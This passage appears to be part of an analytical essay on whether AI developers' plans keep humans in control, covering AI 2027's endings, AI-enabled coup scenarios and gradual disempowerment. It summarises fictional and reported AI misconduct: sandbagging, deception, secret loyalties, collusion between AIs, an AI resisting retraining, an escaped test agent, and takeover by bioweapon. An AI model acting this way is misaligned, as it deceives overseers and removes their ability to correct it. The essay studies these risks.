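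$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. One advantage is that developers could compare models without agreeing on a set of practical tasks.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour and can make it more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

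The proposal is an invitation to other developers and a declaration of intent. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because OpenAI suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The company also says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment. But Downes is right that a developer couldn't break the proposed rule today, because the rule doesn't yet include a numerical limit.

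Anthropic announced its own slowdown the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Unlike the OpenAI proposal, the delay is a decision one company has already made, but it addresses the pace of development, not who would benefit from the result.

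Of all the developers' proposals, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) comes closest to making human control a condition of success. It says that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and treats this as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. The proposed measure doesn't track this goal, because monitoring a model shows whether it is obeying its operators, not whether voters can still influence those operators. Like the proposed bans, a limit on superintelligence could also allow the use of AI that can do many people's jobs.

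### Should a company decide?

The best defence of the developers is that these questions aren't theirs to settle. Nobody elected them, and a company that planned how society should govern itself after superintelligence would be attempting the kind of power grab its critics fear. On this view, the developers are showing restraint by leaving these questions out of their frameworks. A company should make its product safe, tell the public what is coming and leave the rest to democratic institutions.

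The companies have said fairly consistently that they shouldn't make decisions about superintelligence alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes a 2023 post in which Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called for coordination among developers, perhaps through a project led by governments. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, though they didn't yet know how. In the latest proposal, OpenAI again says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Ball also writes that no single company or industry can answer the questions his team is asking.

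This is a strong argument against a company imposing an end state, but a weaker one for saying nothing about it. Developers already affect the outcome through what they sell, whom they sell it to and how quickly. If a government replaces half its officials with a company's AI, the company has helped change how that country is run, whether or not it meant to take a position. Leaving the decision to society also works only if society can still make it.

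A developer could protect people's ability to decide while respecting their right to do so. It could publish figures, which outsiders would struggle to collect, on how often its customers let AI make decisions that nobody checks. It could refuse government contracts that left no practical way to return to human staff. It could also describe the future it expects its work to lead to, as Kokotajlo and colleagues ask laboratories to do, and let the public object while objections can still have some effect.

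## Humans in control as success, and which humans: AI 2027

In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, researchers solve alignment, the United States and China avoid a war, and poverty disappears. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending to show how events might lead to an outcome where "humans remain in control". Those humans are a committee of 10 to 20 people, and the timeline on the AI 2027 summary page labels the last stage "OpenBrain Committee Takeover", after the fictional American company that builds the AI.

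### The two endings

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4. Each copy does AI research better than any person and thinks about 50 times as fast. Training rewarded Agent-4 for success at tasks far more than for honesty, and Agent-4 secretly intends to make the next model loyal to Agent-4. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to some copies and those copies do better at certain alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The White House then puts government officials alongside company managers on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

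In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. The government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and policymaking, and the AI uses the competition with China as an excuse to get more work. Once people have built enough robots under the AI's direction, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon and sends probes to colonise space.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers cut Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, question some of them separately and catch them in contradictory lies, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 multiplies the pace of AI research by 20, down from 70 with Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot without someone noticing, and the researchers can read its reasoning to learn which training methods instil the goals they want.

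By January 2028 the staff have Safer-2, which is aligned and readable. Safer-3 is too complex for people to read, but Safer-2 can check it. In April, Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4. By then the AIs have written most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and the staff have one chance to get it right.

Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. The ending is a forecast, and although they endorse the decision to slow down, they don't endorse many of the choices that follow. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that he considers it a "terrifying path". The group's recommendation, *AI 2040*, would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The slowdown ending is still a useful test case because it assumes that alignment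 works and then describes the next two years.

### What the committee does with an aligned AI

In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The other companies' leaders accept this partly because they get a place in the project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. All of them must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how the AIs should behave.

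The 2028 election is the committee's first political test, because Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world and the members don't all support the same candidate. They agree to give both major parties equal access to it, partly on principle and partly because they fear that someone would go to the press otherwise. They also wonder whether the Spec should balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but they mostly avoid answering.

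In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public and instructs it to make people feel better about AI. Both parties promise a basic income for anyone who loses their job. The President has rejected a compromise with China and is trying to win outright, and both countries are building robot factories and robot weapons.

The AIs negotiate the peace. DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, is misaligned and willing to betray China, so it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. They divide the resources of space between them and design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce their treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only this AI. Safer-4 reports the real terms to the White House, while Chinese leaders and the public hear about a decoy peace treaty. The news is hugely popular, and the Vice President, who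 trailed badly in March, easily wins the presidency in November.

By 2029 many diseases have cures, and a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty, even in developing countries. Owners of AI shares become enormously rich but still rank below the few people who control the AIs. In 2030 the AIs help protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist Party without bloodshed. Elections follow, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

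### Three meanings of "humans in control"

"Humans in control" can mean that the AI does what some people ask and that they can stop or change it. A stricter meaning is that accountable institutions control the AI, so courts, legislators or voters can find out what those people are doing and overrule them. The most demanding meaning is that people in general keep effective influence, even when the people running the AI don't want them to.

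A dictator with an obedient superintelligence controls the AI but answers to nobody. An elected government might control it lawfully and still have little reason to listen to a public whose work and taxes it no longer needed. The slowdown ending moves between these situations:

| Date | Do some people control the AI? | Do accountable institutions control it? | Do people in general have effective influence? |
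|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Barely, because Agent-4 runs much of the company, including its cybersecurity | Partly, because officials join the committee and Congress issues subpoenas | Yes, because public anger helps bring about the slowdown |
| January 2028 | Yes, once Safer-2 is aligned | Weakly, because the President is on the committee but Congress doesn't control it | Yes, but less as jobs disappear |
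| November 2028 | Yes, if the AIs' own safety argument is right | Mostly in form, because the committee chooses to allow a fair election | Doubtful, because voters don't know the real terms of the treaty |
| 2029–2030 | Yes, except that nobody can overrule Consensus-1 on the treaty | Unknown, because the committee may or may not have given up its power | Probably not, because people live on payments and the AI is very good at calming dissent |

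*AI 2027* doesn't measure human influence, so the entries for it are interpretations of the story. The election is the hardest event to judge. Voters have a real choice, because the opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs. When people at town halls ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he mentions a group of experts without giving details and says Congress would be too slow. Voters mostly accept this answer, and nobody falsifies their votes. But the election is fair only because enough committee members vote to keep it fair, and officials with that power aren't very accountable to voters.

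Ordinary people have the most effect on events before anyone has solved alignment. In October 2027, public anger pushes the committee towards slowing down. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off after the employees protest. Their protest works because the company still needs them. By 2029 AIs and robots are on their way to doing nearly everything, so a similar protest would do the company little harm.

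Consensus-1 complicates even the least demanding meaning of "humans in control". The White House knows the real terms, so it is deliberately handing over control on this one subject. The Chinese leaders give up the final say without knowing what they have agreed to. The treaty may well be better than a war, but because the AI ignores later orders, any future institution, however democratic, would have less to control.

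### Whether the committee gives up its power

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think the committee can hold the real power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics mostly alone. They expect people to realise how much power the committee has and demand it back, which would force it either to give up control of the AIs or to use them to subvert democracy. They find both outcomes plausible.

Some committee members might want to spread power widely, and they could tell Congress or the press if others were plotting against democracy. Congress couldn't do much if all the AIs in government, industry and the army opposed it, but a divided committee couldn't use those AIs for one side alone. Members might then prefer sharing power to defending a coup in public. Control could pass to Congress and perhaps eventually to the whole public, since a larger group is more likely to include people who care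 about outsiders.

Other committee members might have no moral objection to seizing power, and could remove or buy off colleagues who objected. Some might fear that a more open government would use superintelligent investigators to uncover their past crimes. Safer-∞, the constantly improving successor to Safer-4, could offer them nonviolent plans that were very unlikely to fail. It might keep elections going while steering public opinion towards whatever the committee wanted.

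Almost everything in this account depends on the committee members' consciences, quarrels and fear of exposure. The public can demand its power back but has no way to enforce the demand. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a larger ruling group might treat outsiders better, but outsiders could be treated well and still have no influence. Kokotajlo and colleagues also suspect that the members will have settled the power struggle among themselves in 2028, because Safer-4 would have seen it coming. By 2030, all the members probably know whether their hold on power is secure, even if nobody outside the committee does.

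### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought by Tom Davidson and colleagues, identifies three main dangers: AIs that openly obey one leader, AIs with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. *AI 2027* describes similar dangers.

A leader could use formal command to seize power. For example, the President could argue that a commander-in-chief should be able to give orders to military AIs. If developers had trained those AIs mainly to follow orders and only half-heartedly to follow the law, the AIs might obey any order that wasn't flagrantly illegal. The President could then invent an excuse to make a coup look lawful.

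A few executives or security staff could give an AI secret loyalties by tampering with its training, so that it worked for them while appearing to obey everyone else. The AI could then pass this loyalty on to the next generation it helped build. Formal command can also lead to secret loyalty, because if the Spec says that AIs must obey the chief executive, the chief executive can order them to make their successors secretly loyal. This probably wouldn't be illegal.

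Replacing staff with loyal AIs is slower but attracts less attention. An executive would continue until no one was left in the organisation who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Superhuman political advice would then help the executive win more power elsewhere, especially if rivals had no such advice or the AI deliberately gave them bad advice.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) describes one such plot at OpenBrain. The chief executive has an internal AI that never refuses requests and keeps no logs. By pretending to investigate spies, he persuades a few submissive employees to give him access to the monitoring systems. Copies of the AI then retrain OpenBrain's models to serve him. When the government creates its Oversight Committee a few months later, it takes away his special access, but the AIs it thinks it controls already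 work for him. Rival companies' AIs inspect OpenBrain's and find nothing. He gains power without a coup by becoming an adviser to a friendly new president, replacing the other advisers with his own people and making the real decisions while the President governs in name only.

The AI Futures Project's guesses for the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, provided there is no AI takeover, range from 2% to 20%. Such a plot would need alignment methods good enough for the chief executive to give the AIs his own goals, but tests too poor for anyone to notice. The project acknowledges that these assumptions are in tension. It adds that the chief executive couldn't easily tell a loyal AI from one that was using him, which might deter some plotters.

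In this version the committee meets and votes much as it does in the slowdown ending, so outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart. Both could meet a success condition that required only an oversight body.

### Countermeasures, and whom they protect

In the slowdown ending, the committee adopts some sensible rules. The Spec prohibits AIs from helping with unapproved attempts to change future AIs' goals, and every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models. Agent-4's successors are also easier to inspect, which makes it harder to plant a hidden loyalty. These rules protect the members from one another, but they would not stop a plan the whole committee supported, because changes to the Spec need no outside approval and outsiders have no right to read the logs.

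Other measures in *AI 2027* would protect outsiders too. Developers could train AIs to follow the law over any individual's orders, and rigorously test military systems for any willingness to help with a coup. AI researchers could refuse to change their successors' goals in secret. Developers could share powerful capabilities widely enough that no faction has much better advice than the rest, and allow the most dangerous uses only while many people are watching. Davidson and colleagues likewise recommend checking models for secret loyalties.

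In a constitutional crisis where the law was unclear, military AIs might stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers. This would help only while the human forces were strong enough to decide the outcome. If the country had already replaced most of its soldiers, whoever had kept a few obedient machines could win.

The AI Futures Project is fairly optimistic that a concerned government could stop a chief executive from taking power, and thinks this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies, and tamper-proof oversight of all their employees, in place before AIs can hide their goals. AIs used inside a company would have to follow the same Spec as other AIs, which would rule out an assistant that never refuses. Ideally, no person or AI would understand the whole security system well enough to defeat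 it.

Government involvement also changes who is best placed to try to take control. The AI Futures Project points out that a head of state could follow much the same path as the company's chief executive. A government that took over the laboratories to stop their executives would therefore also need a check on itself, or it would only move the danger from the company to the presidency.

### Suppose nobody seizes power

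In a better version of the story, every countermeasure works. The AIs refuse to take part in coups, and in 2029 the committee hands control of superintelligence to Congress, an accountable institution.

The economy hasn't changed, though. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the country to a poor one "sitting atop giant oil fields", because almost all of the government's revenue will soon come from AI companies. Most people will live comfortably on a basic income or makeshift government jobs, but the government will no longer depend on their work or taxes. Those who hold power might be generous, as politicians in the story are, but Congress could cut the basic income more easily than its recipients could pressure Congress. (Evidence from real oil states comes later, with the argument about gradual disempowerment.)

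People could still vote, and law-abiding AIs might make their votes more effective than they are now. Officials couldn't quietly ignore a new law, and no army would help a defeated president stay in office. A majority that knew what it wanted might not need the leverage people get from working and paying taxes. However, an AI that obeyed the law would also enforce a law restricting who could vote, unless the constitution prohibited it. Voters would also need a way to form their own opinions.

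That could be difficult in the slowdown ending. Most people rely on a superintelligent adviser on their phone, which tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government has a powerful surveillance system, and Safer-∞'s skill at public relations defuses much of the potential dissent. Some people want to ask Safer-∞ what society should do now that their work is no longer needed, while others fear that it could persuade them of anything. The government mostly leaves people to work this out for themselves. Many turn to consumption and some to religion, and society makes no collective decision about its economy.

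In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, who also worked on the coups report, treats a power grab as only one of three ways power could become concentrated. Economic forces could make a few people rich enough to influence or bypass institutions, and interference with what people know could stop everyone else from noticing or organising. Hadshar thinks the three could reinforce one another. Elections might come too rarely to have much effect if AI was changing the country very quickly.

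In Hadshar's own scenario, a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a government Oversight Council and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the President proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but these usually run on one of the two companies' models and argue for it. By 2035, executives at Apex and its rival could seize the council outright but don't need to.

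The example mixes two problems. Apex's AIs are secretly working for Apex, which good audits might catch. But audits wouldn't change where the government's money came from or give the President an independent source of advice. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagines voters choosing whoever offers "the nicest material sops" while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The voters are getting richer and go along with it, so it's possible that no one ever feels robbed.

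### What the forecasters ask of the companies

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that many people seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI". They would like the companies to explain their aims, perhaps in a ten-page scenario that starts from the present or branches off from *AI 2027*.

In such a scenario, Anthropic could describe which institutions it expects to take over its major decisions and what would let them reject its advice. OpenAI could describe what "human empowerment" would mean for someone with no job in an automated economy. Readers could then see whether a committee, an elected government or the public was in control, and when that changed.

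## How people could lose influence although AI is aligned and nobody seizes power

In the better version of *AI 2027*, superintelligence obeys the law and Congress controls it, but the government no longer depends on most people's work or taxes. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people in that position would still run a substantial risk of losing their influence. Their argument doesn't need a disobedient AI or a conspiracy. It has six steps:

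1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because they needed human labour and thought.
2. AI becomes a better substitute for both.
3. Competition rewards organisations that replace people and punishes those that don't.
4. Voting and consumer choice lose much of their force once institutions can manage without the people doing the voting and choosing.
5. Losses in the economy, in culture and in the state make one another worse.
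6. In the end, people can no longer reverse them.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be global and permanent. They think it could lead to human extinction, because people need a lot of land, food and energy to live well, and an economy that no longer served them might use those resources for something else.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of this and calls it the "Phase 2" problem. Phase 1 is solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, people somehow have to keep control of the future while AI outperforms them by an ever wider margin.

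### Being needed and being able to refuse

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep institutions serving their interests. People act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions cannot function without them. A government that lets its people starve soon runs short of soldiers and taxpayers, whether or not it holds elections. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people in every society so far have had it.

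The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, asks when humans were ever in control to begin with. There is some evidence on Cowen's side. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the American government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. Once they had allowed for the wishes of rich people and organised interest groups, the wishes of the average citizen made almost no difference. (Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because rich people often wanted the same thing.)

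Mowshowitz replies that people's needs counted without anyone having to be in charge. Systems depended on people's cooperation, so they broke down when they strayed too far from what people would tolerate. Even dictators have had to keep enough people alive and fit to work and fight. On this reading, the first premise makes the fairly modest claim that dependence on people has limited how badly institutions could treat them. Gilens and Page's results are compatible with that.

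Plantations depended completely on enslaved people, who had almost no say in anything because their owners could force them to work. Being needed gives people influence only if they can also refuse, so an assessment of their remaining influence should cover what they can still withhold, and from whom.

### What people would have left to bargain with

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, since an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. But Smith allows that if companies can turn energy into more computing power, they might outbid people for the energy.

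Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how useful people would have to be. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI doesn't care about people at all. The AI can be better off agreeing to a division that leaves people better off than they were before AI only if

$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma$$

Here $x_h$ is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before, and $1-\theta$ is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without people. $\gamma$ is the damage people could do if negotiations failed, relative to what the AI can produce.

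In the model, if AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, people need only a fifth of them. An AI that would lose half its output without people is better off leaving them that fifth. If it would lose only a tenth, people must also be able to threaten damage worth more than another tenth. Economic growth helps. If resources became 20 times as productive, people would need only a twentieth, and the loss of a tenth of its output would be enough reason for the AI to leave them that share. But if the AI would lose nothing without people and they could do it no damage, no amount of growth would give it a reason to leave them anything.

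Mohseni points out that the model covers AI that remains a tool as well as misaligned AI. If AI is a tool, everyone else bargains with the people who control it, and the outcome depends on how much those people care about everyone else. Under this model, being useful to the controllers may not be enough to gain from a deal. If several groups can offer the same help, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. To avoid this, workers would have to bargain together or offer something that nobody else could.

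Mohseni explicitly assumes that AI will become less dependent on people as it improves. But people could stay useful indefinitely if new kinds of work keep appearing. The basic model also measures how well off people are, which can rise while their influence falls.

### The price of keeping people in the loop

A company that employs people for work AI does better will lose customers to competitors that use AI. Armies face even stronger pressure to replace people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will inevitably want to replace human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI, and that a government that holds back may look irresponsible. Operations would then become too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee properly.

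In a thought experiment from the debate about the paper, two teams of people and AIs compete for a week, after which only the stronger team survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as strong as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that the people must stay in charge. The second team loses if this condition makes it even slightly weaker.

Real competitive pressure is weaker than in the contest, because real competitors usually survive coming second. A company's owners could also let AI make every daily decision and still decide what to do with the profits. An aligned AI would pursue those profits just as hard for an owner who could overrule it, so the owner's main burden would be making sure that the AI was trustworthy. Participants in the debate disagree about whether this would cause a single delay of perhaps a month or a new delay with every generation of AI,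 which would leave careful owners further and further behind.

Whether owners keep control of the AI matters much less for employees. An owner with perfect control has just as much reason to replace them, and perhaps more, since a reliable AI is easier to put in charge of their work. The third premise is therefore convincing about workers but much less so about owners.

### A budget that stops depending on wages

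Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI to have little incentive to represent its citizens. In a hypothetical country, wages initially total $600 billion a year and all other income totals $400 billion. The government taxes wages at 30% and other income at 15%. Companies then automate most work, and the economy triples.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before | Midway | Late | Late, with a higher tax on AI |
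|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 450 | 150 | 150 |
| Income from AI and other capital | 400 | 1,050 | 2,850 | 2,850 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Tax on other income | 60 | 157.5 | 427.5 | 855 |
| Total revenue | 240 | 292.5 | 472.5 | 900 |
| Part of revenue from wages | 75% | 46% | 10% | 5% |

Revenue nearly doubles between the first column and the third, so the finance ministry may not notice anything wrong. As a share of the economy, though, revenue falls from 24% to about 16%, because the country taxes wages more heavily than profits. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of the European Union, where automation raises tax receipts by less than it raises output.

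In the last column the government doubles its tax on other income, perhaps to pay everyone a basic income. That might be a very good policy, but it makes the government depend even less on its people. If all the workers in the first column stayed at home for a month, they could stop most of the economy and cost the government up to a twelfth of its revenue (20 out of 240). In the last column the automated companies would keep operating without them, and the government would lose 3.75 out of 900.

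The companies have gained the leverage that the workers lost. If five of them split the 855 billion equally, each would pay 171 billion, nearly four times as much as all the country's workers combined. Any one of them could alarm the government by threatening to leave. A sales tax wouldn't give the workers back their leverage, because most people would pay it with money the government had given them.

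Some governments might collect little tax on the profits from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) concludes that Britain's ordinary corporate tax would miss almost all of the lasting profit from AI, because British companies would pay it out as licence fees, which they can deduct from their taxable income. To tax that profit, the government would need a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the fees as they left the country.

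Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much, since many Americans pay no federal income tax and can still vote. Mowshowitz thinks that when people get their way, it is because they could strike, rebel or not turn up for work. This is a fair correction, and the falling share of tax revenue from wages is probably more useful as a sign that the country can do without people's work than as the reason politicians stop listening.

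### What oil states can show

In political science, a rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from a source such as oil and needs little tax from its people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this idea to AI and argues that governments should pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so.

The best-known test of the idea is Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which covers 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross compared each country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its democracy score on a scale from 0 to 10, allowing for other influences such as income. A country that depended on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of it. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce the pressure for democracy,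 oil money pays for security forces, and an oil economy creates fewer of the jobs that help people organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil producers may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. They instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did harm democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

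The dispute isn't over, but if Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the money matters a great deal. Oil wealth also seems to help dictators stay in power more than it helps anyone overthrow an established democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. However, most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show that a democracy can survive when its people no longer need to work or pay taxes.

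The comparison probably understates the danger from AI in one respect. Even the richest oil state needs people to pump the oil and police the country, whereas AI could do both jobs. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the country's exports, which helped bring down the shah within months. A government with automated oil fields and an automated police force would have had less to fear from the strikers.

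AI states may also do better than oil states, because several of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are old democracies with courts and political habits that most oil states never had. Their citizens could also use AI to watch the government and organise against it. The studies support the claim that a government's source of income can affect how it treats its people, but they can't show how strong the effect would be in a country where machines also governed.

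### Living off capital

The optimistic argument is that if AI did all the work, all income would come from capital, including the AI itself, that people would still own this capital, and that aligned AI would invest it for them at least as well as any fund manager does today. Even if AIs earned wages, developers could copy them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left.

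*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, describes a future in which humanity becomes a class of rentiers, who live off what they own and contribute little or nothing. According to the essay, this could happen and might even be close to the best realistic outcome, but ownership alone would not keep people in charge.

One problem is that investors would have to own the right assets. In a rapidly changing economy, much of the wealth may go to companies that didn't exist a few years earlier or that don't sell shares to the public. In 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic because of ordinary financial regulation, not misaligned AI. Such restrictions would hold back AI investors too, as a critic of the paper pointed out, so they favour well-connected people over everyone else more than they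 favour AI over people.

Property also depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives off their assets in an automated economy has nothing to fall back on if they lose them. Defenders of the paper compare such owners with the British king. The tax office still collects money in his name, but he has very little say in how it is spent. Others answer that kings lost their powers in open conflict. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and an invasion drove out James II. That history looks more like power grabs than gradual disempowerment, and it suggests that present-day owners would notice an attempt on their property and fight it.

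The whole argument is about people who own a lot, and most people don't. Suppose that in the invented country the poorer half of the population earns a quarter of all wages and owns 2% of the capital. Before automation its income is

$$0.25 \times 600 + 0.02 \times 400 = 158$$

billion dollars, or about 16% of the total. Late in the process it is

$$0.25 \times 150 + 0.02 \times 2{,}850 = 94.5$$

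billion, or about 3%. The economy has tripled, the richest owners have done extremely well, and half the country is poorer than before. Secure property rights would preserve this distribution. They could protect people in general only if people in general owned a large part of the capital before their wages disappeared.

### Advisers who tell the truth

Perhaps none of this would happen if everyone had an honest superintelligent adviser. A voter could ask whether a new law would weaken the public's position, and if so, the adviser would explain how and suggest what to do about it. Critics of the paper conclude that gradual disempowerment would be a form of misalignment. Hardly anyone wants to lose all influence, they argue, so if people did lose it, their AIs must have been failing them.

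The conclusion follows only if people ask, listen and are able to act. People want contradictory things. Someone may want to still have influence in 20 years but also want a quiet life, a cheaper service today and an adviser who agrees with their politics. An AI that faithfully follows those wishes could help them drift into a position they will regret. AI companies would also have a commercial reason to sell pleasant advisers, and governments might prefer AI that flatters their policies.

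*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily disempowering, but becomes so if it leaves people with, for instance, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. The study treats the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent and structural. A country could suffer that loss even if every citizen saw the situation clearly.

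An accounts clerk may know that replacing clerks with AI weakens all clerks' bargaining power and still be unable to stop it, because no single employer will keep a more expensive department to preserve other people's leverage. An aligned AI adviser could suggest a union or a new law, and could even help negotiate one. This would help a lot while employers still needed clerks. Ten years later, the same advice might be correct but no longer help, because employers might not need clerks.

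Corrigible AI, meaning AI that people can reliably correct, would help whoever has the authority to correct it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks it would solve the problem, but if a minister can correct the ministry's AI, citizens still have to influence the minister.

Mowshowitz suggests asking an aligned superintelligence how to prevent gradual disempowerment, and considers this much less reckless than asking a possibly misaligned one to solve alignment. The plan fails if people have already taken steps they can't undo, which might include releasing powerful AI to everyone.

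People could also lose influence over culture, because AI will probably make most of what they watch and read. Critics of the paper reply that people will remain the audience, and that those who fall for harmful ideas will visibly do badly, so others will learn not to copy them. But culture also shapes what audiences want. In the past, a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out, which limited how harmful a successful culture could be. That limit weakens if machines keep everything running regardless.

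The French court read Voltaire although he mocked it, because nobody on its side was as witty. AI could give every side writing that good. One participant in the debate finds this reassuring, because even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of the content, they could probably still make enough good material to compete. This seems right as long as the people who choose what appears on everyone's screen don't block that material.

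### Whether people would fight back

The fifth premise is that automation reinforces itself. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, which weakens the rules and makes public attitudes friendlier, and this leads to more automation. Each step also leaves people with less money and fewer allies to resist the next.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who see their jobs disappearing fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and as farm workers did when they smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union protects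 workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. It therefore looks unlikely that people will lose influence in the same way everywhere.

This is the most useful criticism of the paper, because it draws attention to the years when the outcome is still open. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI, when the studios couldn't make programmes without them. The machine-breakers were less successful, and Jedlička accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. Both cases fit the idea that resistance works while employers need the people who resist. It is much harder to predict whether enough people will resist in time, especially if the early years of automation make most of them richer.

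International competition could also undo what resistance achieves, because a government whose rival automates faster will face pressure to catch up. Differences between countries might then only delay the loss of influence. But a large country with a good army can tolerate some inefficiency, and many countries have kept expensive labour laws for decades without a rival conquering them.

Irreversibility is the least certain part of the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. AI doing a job that people used to do falls far short of that. A country's citizens could lose their influence for years and still have courts, a free press and enough essential work to force a change. Mowshowitz thinks people could pass the point of no return long before they suffered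 its worst effects, and that this might take less than five to ten years. Nobody has a good way to tell where that point is, and a warning that relies on recognising it may come too late.

### Most people or everybody?

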